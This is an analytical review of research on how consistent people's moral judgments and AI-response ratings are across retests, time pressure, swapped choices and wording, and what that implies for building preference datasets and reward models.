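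Difficulty could explain both the slower responses and the changed answers. A person who sees two patients as nearly equal takes longer to decide and is more likely to change their answer. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart answered more consistently (a correlation of 0.43). The number of differences between the patients mattered much less. One easy pair differed on all five features, like the hard ones, and still reached 99% stability.

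This evidence is somewhat circular, because the priority scores come partly from the inconsistent answers. The repeated pairs supplied 12 of the 60 questions in each session, and a formula fitted to someone who alternates between two patients will tend to give them similar scores. The study also didn't assign response times. Even so, difficulty is a more plausible explanation than a couple of extra seconds of thought making people erratic. It would also fit the mouse-tracking study of chatbot answers, where longer reading went with lower agreement between raters. If difficulty is the cause, we can't infer from these response times what would happen if everyone spent ten minutes on the same hard pair.

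Some participants may change their answers without changing their views. A participant who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one today and the other tomorrow. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility and add that the choice still matters to the patients. A forced choice doesn't record the tie, even if the participant's considered judgment is that the hospital should draw lots. Developers can't simply leave out the hard pairs, because close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another. Answers to easy pairs are stable partly because almost any set of priorities leads to the same choice.

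### Changes after a week

People also change their answers to the dilemmas that moral psychologists use most. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six stories in which someone could cause one death to save five others. Participants rated the act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round to make the stories harder to recognize.

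On average, 49% of participants gave a story a different rating the second time. Many of these shifts were small, but 14% of participants crossed the midpoint, switching between saying the agent should act and saying the agent should not. The share who crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the story. Their ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them were not just moving between ratings near the midpoint.

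The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, which implies another ceiling. By a standard result in psychological measurement, if the errors on the two occasions are independent, a single rating can't correlate with anything else, including a considered judgment, at more than the square root of 0.66, or about 0.81. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong saw no systematic difference between their 0.66 and the correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 that earlier studies had found when retesting a questionnaire about general moral statements. They made this comparison with dilemmas that deliberately set moral concerns against each other, which might have made the ratings unusually unstable.

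Someone who reverses her rating after talking a dilemma over with a friend may have moved closer to her considered judgment, which would make her second answer a better proxy than her first. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, examined whether people changed their ratings for reasons like this and found that such reasons did not easily account for the shifts. The remaining explanations are mood, inattention, indifference, or a different thought coming to mind on the day.

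### Repeated ratings of AI responses

None of those participants rated AI output. Direct retests of preference labels are few and small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was only slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), and the researchers excluded these slight preferences when testing their models. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive, which is mostly a matter of taste and usefulness, and ten people are too few for a firm estimate. But as in the kidney study, people were less consistent when the choice was close.

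People seem more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point, but this is a lenient test on such a short scale. Different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each annotator may have had a settled but different idea of what "similar" meant.

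Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI were, which is closer to a moral judgment but concerns the request, not the AI's answer. The researchers paired similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

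These rates count reasonable differences as well as real inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM contained an identical response, and a person may have good reason to score two different answers to the same question differently. The 56% figure appears to come from a much larger pool of pairs with similar prompts, whose responses may have differed. An appendix lists nearly 44,000 such pairs, 55% of them inconsistent.

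All 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, the first request is about how a school records grades and the second is about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. An annotator who scored the second request 20 points higher counts toward the 36%, even though the researchers considered that difference correct.

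The other three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers considered the two requests in each pair equivalent. For these pairs, 71% of the score differences were 15 points or less, and 17% were more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, both requests were for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems, worded in different technical terms. One annotator gave the first a harm score of 100 and the second a 0.

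Inconsistent ratings matter most when a change in wording shifts them systematically, because averaging across annotators doesn't remove the shift. About a quarter of annotators scored the two reactor requests more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 80 for the first wording to 65 for the second. Almost as many (22%) gave scores that far apart on a pair about reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws, but individual changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the averages were 48 and 49.

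One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and others might disagree about the reactor pair. In the first version, the AI was told to ignore alarms, which sounds reckless to anyone. The second version referred to suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms, which a layperson might take for routine engineering. If so, the annotator who gave 100 and 0 lacked technical knowledge rather than a view about harm. A follow-up survey by the same team had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and two participants (about 13%) shifted their ratings by 15 points or more.

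### Having no opinion and forming one on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues describe two older lines of research that offer explanations for such wavering. The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey questions, asked months apart, correlated only weakly on several political issues. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

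In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead that people construct their preferences when asked, because they don't have a complete ranking of everything they might have to choose between. This explains why someone can choose A over B and then give B the higher score when rating each one. A rater answering the question about the father's car may think of road safety today and the father's dignity tomorrow, and give conflicting answers that each rest on something she cares about.

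Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types. A measurement artifact is an answer from someone who misread the item or misunderstood the task, and a genuine preference is a real attitude, which may still be unsettled. They then sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave identical responses from the same model to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points.

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
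|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

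Non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases in the table, but the researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted. The percentage therefore doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, let alone in preference data generally.

It also does not show that raters lack moral opinions. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this strong link between content and type as support for their scheme, but it follows largely from how they sorted the cases. They chose "non-attitude" when they could not think of any reasonable preference a person might have about the content, and greetings are bound to fit that description.

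A simpler explanation for the greeting is that the annotator may have thought it was fine all three times but not known what number a fine greeting deserves. If asked whether the reply was acceptable, the annotator might have given the same answer each time, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that kind of question for routine content. They acknowledge that their labels are interpretations, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

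Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording, which counts against carelessness as the whole explanation. But people who pass an attention check can still lose focus later, and the researchers themselves attributed some of the scores in the table to poor reading.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

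Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable ratings in PluriHarms are biased as well as random, because the less consistent annotators were more lenient. Averaging more ratings would reduce the random error but not this bias. The average harm scores of the more and less consistent halves of annotators differed by 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

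The researchers measured inconsistency by how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, not by whether the annotator rated the same item differently a second time. They divided the variance of those scores by the variance of randomly chosen sets of the same person's scores. A high ratio means that the person scored prompts on the same theme very differently. An unstable annotator would have a high ratio, but so would a careful one who saw that one privacy question was trivial and another dangerous. Most annotators' scores varied less within a theme than in the random sets.

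The effects are also smaller than they first appear. If the two halves differ by 13 points, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.5 points. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators and depend on whether the score is above or below 50. An appendix reports that verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Some prompts score so close to 50 that almost any change of panel could change the verdict. Drawing panels from a randomly chosen half would show how many prompts this affects.

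Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question. It is also unclear whether the stricter verdicts are closer to what people would conclude after careful thought. A developer who drops the lenient annotators based on this ratio might be removing noise or one side of a moral disagreement. Nor could developers usefully screen annotators in advance by age, politics, education or personality, which predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio.

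Showing raters some items twice is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least twenty other items in between, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify only the least consistent raters. Someone who gives the same answer 76% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 57% to 95% on twenty repeats. Pooling the repeats across all raters would give a good estimate of how stable the dataset's ratings are.

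Asking each rater the same question again cannot show whether different raters understand it differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every consistency check, but their labels would measure different things.

### Swapped choices

Another way to test a preference is to check whether raters notice when their choice is switched. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's public preference data. After some of the choices, a new page showed the response the worker had selected and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that called it the worker's choice. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

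One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. That answer was then swapped for one that wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant justified the choice by praising the swapped answer for giving "specific and accurate information". Wu takes the results as evidence that people construct preferences during the task.

But people who don't notice a swap may still have had reasons for their first choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, just over a third, the written reasons matched the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen, so these participants still had their original reasons in mind. Another 42 justifications drew on the swapped response, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Language models sorted the justifications, followed by a manual check, so the exact shares may be somewhat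 off.

The page made swaps hard to spot because it showed only one response and left out the labels A and B. A person can prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs for a good reason and forget a moment later which one they chose. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. A paid worker who suspects a glitch may decide to carry on without reporting it.

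Wu argues that this silent awareness makes no difference to developers, who would receive the same corrupted label either way. But in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the choice, so the platform records the original click. Neither the 91% nor Wu's separate experiment on reward models, which used deliberately corrupted labels, shows how many ordinary labels are wrong. A researcher could test whether the first choices were arbitrary only by showing people the same pairs again and checking whether they chose the same way, which Wu lists as future work.

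Moral convictions may be harder to swap unnoticed than views about chatbot answers. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their stated moral and political attitudes. In the original version of the experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed 13% of the swaps.

### What an unstable choice can still record

A rater who gives different answers to the same question may still have a preference. If she picks A over B three times out of four, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can defensibly train on it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% chance of choosing A corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. On this view, her occasional choice of B reflects real considerations in B's favour, and a reward model that learned a small gap would represent her quite well.

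Ghafouri and colleagues think this reply works for many constructed preferences but fails in two other situations. If the rater has no view at all, we can't learn anything about her values from her variation. And if she always chooses whichever option comes first, her choices depend on the layout, and a model should not learn that dependence. Enough repetitions in both orders would bring both raters to about 50%, and the formula would then correctly give a gap of zero, but neither problem can be detected from a single label.

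A rater's weak preference for A is also weaker evidence of her considered judgment than of her future clicks. She may lean towards A because its merits come to mind faster, then settle firmly on B once she has weighed B's merits too.

Collecting labels from more people doesn't show whether each person would give the same answer twice. Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose A. All 100 might be unsure but lean towards A, each with a 75% chance of choosing it, or 75 might firmly believe in A and 25 in B. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two cases. The unsure raters would repeat their first answers about 63% of the time, and the firm believers would nearly always repeat theirs.

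## What time pressure does to moral judgments

People's moral answers vary even when the question and the time allowed stay the same. Time pressure could also shift those answers systematically. If it always pushed them in the same direction, developers could measure the shift and correct for it. The best-known theory of moral judgment predicts a particular direction.

### Greene's dual-process theory

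The psychologist Joshua Greene developed his theory partly to explain why people respond differently to two similar dilemmas. In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person to save five, but most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

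Psychologists call an answer *utilitarian* if it favours the act that saves more lives, and *deontological* if it fits a rule against harming people. The labels apply whatever the person's reasons. If someone refuses to push a man to his death to save others because he is afraid of the police, his answer still counts as deontological.

According to Greene, the thought of pushing someone to his death quickly produces a negative emotion that supports the deontological answer. The utilitarian answer comes from slower reasoning about harms and benefits, which has to override the emotion. People in a hurry should therefore give more deontological answers, especially when the harm is direct and physical.

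Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, describe some of the evidence behind the theory. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, give more utilitarian answers than other people. When Greene's team made participants search for digits while judging dilemmas, the distraction slowed only their utilitarian answers. But Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, point out that it didn't change which answers participants gave. They also cite the psychologist Jonathan Baron and others, who found that people take longer over whichever answer is unusual for a dilemma. Most people refuse to push the stranger, so those who approve of pushing may be slow because they find the choice difficult rather than because they reason more.

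Two rival accounts don't predict that time pressure makes deontological answers more likely. If Haidt is right that reasoning mostly defends a judgment people have already made, extra time should make little difference. Gürçay and Baron propose that deontological and utilitarian answers come to mind at the same time, and that which one people choose depends on the person and the dilemma.

### Three ways to vary thinking time

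The simplest way to test time pressure is to give one group a deadline and another group unlimited time. In 2011, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig used a deadline in an experiment with 67 people. In a second experiment, they told 80 other people either to answer as fast as possible or to deliberate carefully. In both experiments, people who answered fast gave more deontological answers to dilemmas in which someone intentionally uses physical force to harm a person, as the theory predicts. Speed made no difference in the other dilemmas.

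Cummins and Cummins saw two problems with the deadline experiment. Participants had up to 35 seconds to read each story, so they may have started deciding while they read. And "yes" was always the utilitarian answer, so hurried people may simply have preferred to say no. In their own first experiment, with 189 students, they controlled reading time by scrolling each story up the screen two and a half lines at a time. The deadline group then had about 4.4 seconds to answer the question, plus two more seconds if they missed the deadline.

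Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, also used a deadline. Their 53 Italian students read each scenario at their own pace. One group then had eight seconds to read the proposed action and accept or reject it, while the other had no time limit.

Tinghög and colleagues gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds. The other half had a *forced delay* and could not answer until 35 seconds had passed.

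In the *two-response method*, the same person answers quickly and then again after a chance to think. Cummins and Cummins used it in their second experiment. The 65 students gave a first answer within six seconds and a second with no time limit. Half were asked whether it was appropriate to act and the other half whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to act, so "no" was the utilitarian answer for the second group.

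Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, added a third answer, given after group discussion. They read the switch dilemma aloud to 119 female Japanese undergraduates, who answered within five seconds and later answered again with no time limit. The students then discussed the dilemma for about five minutes in groups of three or four and answered a final time.

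### Conflicting results

| Study and dilemmas | Quick condition | Slower condition | Utilitarian, quick | Utilitarian, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins and Cummins, experiment 1: harm as a side effect, without physical force | About 4.4 seconds | No limit | 39% | 54% |
| Cummins and Cummins, experiment 2: "appropriate to act?" | 6 seconds | Second answer, no limit | 46% | 45% |
| Cummins and Cummins, experiment 2: "appropriate to refuse?" | 6 seconds | Second answer, no limit | 42% | 47% |
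| Tinghög and colleagues: four dilemmas | At most 35 seconds | At least 35 seconds | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues: switch dilemma | 5 seconds | Second answer, no limit | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues: switch-type | At most 8 seconds | No limit | 71% | 68% |
| Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues: footbridge-type | At most 8 seconds | No limit | 22% | 22% |

Cummins and Cummins come closest to supporting Greene's theory. In both experiments, people with more time gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas that divided participants most and took them longest. The result held in the second experiment whether "yes" or "no" was the utilitarian answer, so a habit of saying no under pressure can't explain it. But in the first experiment, the deadline affected answers to dilemmas without physical force more than answers to those where someone deliberately uses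 it, which is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

Tinghög and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and found no significant overall effect. Their results are consistent with time pressure changing the share of utilitarian judgments by anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 7, which leaves little room for the fall Greene predicted. They also found no significant overall effect in a separate experiment, in which they gave 311 Swedish students a distracting or tiring task.

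Approval differed on individual dilemmas. Under time pressure, 66% approved of hitting the switch, compared with 59% after the delay. On the footbridge, 25% approved of pushing under pressure and 15% after the delay, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But on a dilemma about throwing an injured man out of an overloaded lifeboat, approval was lower under pressure (46%) than after the delay (51%). These opposite differences partly cancelled out in the overall average.

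"Quick" also meant different things in different studies. The switch dilemma used by Tinghög and colleagues is 113 words long. If the clock starts when the text appears, an adult reading at 240 words a minute needs about 28 of the 35 seconds allowed just to read it. A participant who answered after 34 seconds and another who answered after 36 would have had nearly the same time to think but would be in different groups. The researchers did check that a time limit made people choose less carefully, but they used a short puzzle about jellybeans and compared a seven-second limit with a twenty-second delay. This check doesn't show that 35 seconds hurried anyone through a dilemma.

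The slower conditions weren't very slow either. With unlimited time, participants in Cummins and Cummins's first experiment took between 3 and 8 seconds on average to decide, depending on the dilemma, and those in the Italian study took about 9 or 10. Twenty minutes of inquiry could change people's judgments even if taking ten seconds rather than five doesn't, so these null results can't show that quick answers match considered judgments.

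### Why the Japanese students changed their answers

Hashimoto and colleagues found the clearest shift away from utilitarian answers. The share of participants who would pull the lever fell from 52.9% to 43.7%, then to 37.0% after the group discussion. The researchers had expected time pressure to reduce utilitarian answers, as Greene's theory predicts.

Hashimoto and colleagues also asked the students how much they agreed with ten statements about the dilemma. Students who did not want to be responsible for the one person's death were less likely to favour pulling the lever. Agreement with statements about dignity and rights did not consistently predict students' answers once the researchers controlled for the other attitudes. The students also became more reluctant to take responsibility between their first answer and the end of the discussion. The researchers conclude that "deontological"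 may be the wrong word for these students, who seem to have been avoiding responsibility more than following a rule. They connect this to Japanese society, where they think people have more to lose from a bad reputation.

But the study can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the procedure. Every student answered in the same order, and nobody answered three times without the extra time or the discussion. Between their first and second answers, the students also filled in the questionnaire, which included a statement that they were likely to regret victimizing one person. That may have given some of them a reason they hadn't thought of. The discussion could also have introduced new arguments, and students sitting with friends and classmates may have moved towards the answer that would look better to the group.

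It therefore isn't clear that the final answers were more considered than the first. A student who realizes after five minutes that she could not live with having killed someone may have understood her own view better. Another student who ticks the same box because she is worried about what her friends will think fails one of Rawls's conditions, since the verdict now has consequences for her.

### Quick utilitarian answers

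A two-response experiment, which asks people for a quick answer and then another after deliberation, can test more directly whether deliberation turns deontological answers into utilitarian ones. *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports four such studies. People who gave a utilitarian answer after deliberating had usually given the same answer at the start, so they hadn't needed the extra time to correct a deontological impulse. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) reports evidence from three studies that people who give deontological answers also have some intuitive sense of the benefits they are rejecting.

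A participant in a two-response study might repeat her first answer to look consistent. Bago and De Neys replied that about 85% of answers were utilitarian in a pretest where people answered only once, and that the figure for final answers in their main study was almost the same. This makes it unlikely that the first answer pushed everyone's final answer in one direction. But a wish to stick with the first answer could still have stopped equal numbers of people from switching each way, which would leave the average unchanged.

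*Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a journal commentary, concludes that the dual-process theory gets much right but needs revision, and suggests dropping the idea that one kind of answer comes to mind sooner. People could still reach deontological and utilitarian answers through different processes, but a deadline would not favour the deontological ones. If so, developers can't simply assume that hurried ratings give rules too much weight and adjust the ratings to compensate.

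### What people do with the extra time

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, argue that researchers have concentrated on how much people think and neglected what they think about. In their first experiment, they asked half of 165 participants to think about reasons that would justify their answers and the other half to follow their gut reaction.

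Their dilemmas came in four versions. The action either broke a moral norm by causing harm or followed one by preventing harm, and its good effects were either larger or smaller than its bad effects. People who care about consequences change their answer when the balance of effects changes, while people who care about norms change theirs when the action goes from causing harm to preventing it. People who dislike getting involved say no to all four. The trolley dilemmas match only the version in which the action causes harm but does more good than bad, so a "no" could come from respect for the norm or from a general reluctance to act. The Japanese students' answers had the same ambiguity.

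On that one version, thinking about reasons made no significant difference. But across all four versions, in all three of the team's experiments, it made people more sensitive to moral norms and had no reliable effect on their sensitivity to consequences. This is almost the reverse of Greene's prediction that reflection mainly helps people count costs and benefits. The effect did not depend on how long people took. In the third experiment, the researchers asked a separate group to pause and think about their *intuitions*, and thinking about reasons still had a different effect.

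In the first experiment, participants who thought about reasons also expected to justify some of their answers, and people may cite norms because norms are easy to defend to a stranger. If so, a rating platform that asks for written reasons may get more rule-based ratings than one that only allows more time. Asking for reasons after the rating may have much less effect. Ng and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people who chose first and then evaluated reasons on either side rarely changed their minds.

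### Haste and helping strangers

*The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested everyday moral choices rather than dilemmas about killing one person to save five. It used thirty situations in which someone needs help while the participant is busy with something important. Participants read each situation at their own pace, then chose whether to help. The first experiment had three groups of 50 Chinese participants. Those with no time limit chose to help in 34% of cases, compared with 62% for those with a three-second limit and 69% for those with a 1.9-second limit.

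In a second experiment, with 120 people, the person in need was a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. Time pressure raised helping from 91% to 98% for friends, from 62% to 75% for acquaintances, and from 19% to 35% for strangers. Helping depended much more on the relationship than on time pressure.

These results need replication before anyone relies on their size. Several reported effect sizes don't match the test statistics beside them. For the main result in the first experiment, the statistics imply that time pressure explained about 70% of the variation, but the paper reports 34%. The same key meant "help" throughout, so a hurried participant may have pressed it out of habit. The situations were also imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by choosing to help. Tinghög and colleagues had people choose between keeping real money and giving it to charity, with either a seven-second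 limit or a seven-second delay. They found no significant difference, with 44% of decisions going to charity under pressure and 46% after the delay.

If time pressure really does increase helping, a developer who assumes that slower answers are better would have to conclude that people really think they should carry on with their own business. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, calls it a fallacy to treat the output of slow thinking as correct by definition. A person with unlimited time may realize she has a good reason not to help, such as being the only doctor on duty, or she may use the time to find an excuse. Rawls's conditions help here because they concern the quality of the judgment, so a self-serving excuse fails them however long she spent on it.

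### What an unchanged average can hide

Quick ratings can match a group's average considered judgment even when they don't match any individual rater's. Suppose half of a group of raters choose response A over response B after ten seconds, and half choose it after an hour's thought. This could happen if nobody changed their mind, or if everyone did, with those who first chose A switching to B and the others switching to A.

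Experiments that compare separate groups can't show how many people would change their answer under time pressure. Tinghög and colleagues found that 66% approved of hitting the switch under pressure and 59% after a delay. If the two groups are otherwise alike, at least 7% of people would answer differently under the two conditions. The true share could be as high as 75%, with 41% approving only when hurried and 34% only after waiting, though such extreme switching is unlikely.

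A group average is enough if developers only need to know how many people accept a policy, since opposite changes in raters' answers cancel out. But a reward model learns from particular responses. If raters change their answers in opposite directions on different responses, the overall average can stay the same while the model learns the wrong preferences. Judgments of the switch and lifeboat dilemmas moved in opposite directions like this.

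Judging from the averages, spreads and test statistics that Hashimoto and colleagues published, students' five-second ratings had a correlation of about 0.75 with the same students' untimed ratings and about 0.6 with their ratings after the discussion. When the British participants re-rated dilemmas after a week, with no change in the time allowed, the correlation between their two ratings was 0.66. The students' quick ratings therefore predicted their later ones roughly as well as a rating usually predicts its own repeat.

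This is encouraging for quick ratings, but it comes from a single dilemma, and the answers were only minutes apart, so the students could remember what they had said. The correlation also doesn't measure a shift that everyone shares. It would have been 1 if every student had moved one point towards leaving the lever alone. The number who favoured pulling the lever fell from 63 of the 119 students at first to 44 at the end, which reversed the majority verdict.

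A better test would also include people who answer quickly both times. Their answers would show how much switching happens without deliberation, and researchers could then attribute only the additional switching in the other group to deliberation. Cummins and Cummins had no such comparison group, so some of the switching in their second experiment may be ordinary inconsistency. They found a shift only on the most divisive dilemmas, where people's answers are also least stable. However, random switching on an evenly divided question should not favour one side.

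### From hurried choices to a trained algorithm

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when a computer learns from hurried choices. They studied which films people chose, not moral judgments or ratings of AI output. But they tested whether people favoured recommendations from others of their own race and gender, a bias that many would reject on reflection.

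In their model, u is how much a user would value an item on reflection, and g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − b·g)))

The bias b reduces the influence of u, an item's value to the user, when the item comes from outside her group. Agan and colleagues assume that b is larger when people choose quickly. If u is 1, a user clicks on an own-group item 73% of the time. With a bias of 0.2, she clicks on an equally good item from outside the group 69% of the time. An algorithm that treats clicks as a direct measure of value would estimate the second item's value to her as 0.8 instead of 1.

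In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and were told this wasn't much time. The rest had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer appeared to belong to their own demographic group, compared with 1.4 points for the others.

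The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices, and had both rank films for the same set of users, whose choices were not in the training data. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 positions higher than other recommendations, compared with about one position for the algorithm trained on unrushed choices.

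The direction fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. If the two estimates of people's own bias are about equally precise, chance would produce a gap as large as 1.7 points more than one time in ten. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found differences of 0.5 points in the rushed group and 0.8 in the unrushed group, neither statistically significant. The algorithms trained on those choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 positions after rushed choices and 1.9 after unrushed ones.

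Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm can make a small bias easier to see. Most of what leads someone to choose a film is particular to that person and isn't recorded in the data. The algorithm predicts from a few features, such as genre and the reviewer's race, so a slight preference that many people share can strongly affect its rankings. A tiny difference in predicted clicks can also move a film several places in the rankings.

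The team found a similar pattern on Facebook. They compared its News Feed, which ranks friends' posts that users mostly scroll past, with its friend suggestions, which users say they consider more carefully. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower even when users said they wanted to see them just as much. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. In India, they found the same difference between the two systems when they tested for bias between Hindus and Muslims. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and the researchers could not see how either one worked. Laboratory evidence also fits the idea. In six experiments with 2,424 participants, *People Favor In-group Over Out-group Close Friends More Strongly* (2025) reports stronger favouritism in people's automatic evaluations of their own friends than in their non-automatic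 ones.

Agan (2025) registered two larger laboratory experiments under the same title as the paper, each with 1,600 white men and planned for July 2025. One would again use a five-minute limit and the other a one-minute limit, because the team didn't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The registry entry, last updated on 18 July 2025, lists the project as "in development" and gives no results. The experiments may be too small to settle the question, because they can reliably detect only gaps of at least 2.1 points between rushed and unrushed bias, and the gap in the first experiment was 1.7 points.

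### Trolley dilemmas and AI responses

None of these experiments asked people to judge AI output. Trolley dilemmas resemble preference labelling in that participants choose between two options within seconds, have no personal stake in the outcome, and move straight on to the next case. But a dilemma gives participants all the relevant facts in a short paragraph, to be accepted without checking. After reading it, they only have to weigh the options, so a deadline reduces the time they have for that.

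Much of the work of comparing AI responses is reading and checking them before judging. The items in the mouse-tracking study of chatbot answers averaged 356 words, which take about a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. A rater with a 35-second limit would read about 140 of them and have no time to check a medical claim or notice that a quoted law doesn't exist. The evaluators Wen and colleagues recruited to check AI answers under a time limit faced the same difficulty.

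In a made-up example, a man asks a chatbot how to tell his sister that their mother's savings are nearly gone. One response suggests a kind and honest way to begin the conversation, then advises him in its last paragraph to hide the bank statements that show he borrowed some of the money. A rater who stops reading halfway chooses this response over a blunter one that is honest throughout. Her view of deceiving a sister hasn't changed, and she would have applied it if she had read to the end. Her haste hasn't made her judgment more deontological or more utilitarian.

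So the disagreement over trolley dilemmas matters less for AI ratings than it first seems. Even if deadlines never changed how people weigh one life against five, they could still lead raters to approve of conduct they had not read about or claims they had not checked. Extra time has a clearer benefit for reading and checking. In the Oxford pilot study, judgments of factual statements became more accurate as time limits grew. After a rater has read and checked both responses, she may still face a close moral choice, such as whether the chatbot should urge the man to confess the loan or leave that decision to him. The dilemma experiments are most relevant to that choice, but developers cannot reliably tell from them which way to correct a hurried answer.

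## Wording, answer format and the look of the text

The wording and layout of a question can affect ratings even when raters have plenty of time. Both are part of the *elicitation conditions*, which cover everything about how developers ask for a rating: the time allowed, the wording, the answer format, the order of items, the workload and the pay. If a wording pushes ratings in one direction, as happened with the reactor requests in PluriHarms, the result is a systematic shift.

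### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 of them and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group was given the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

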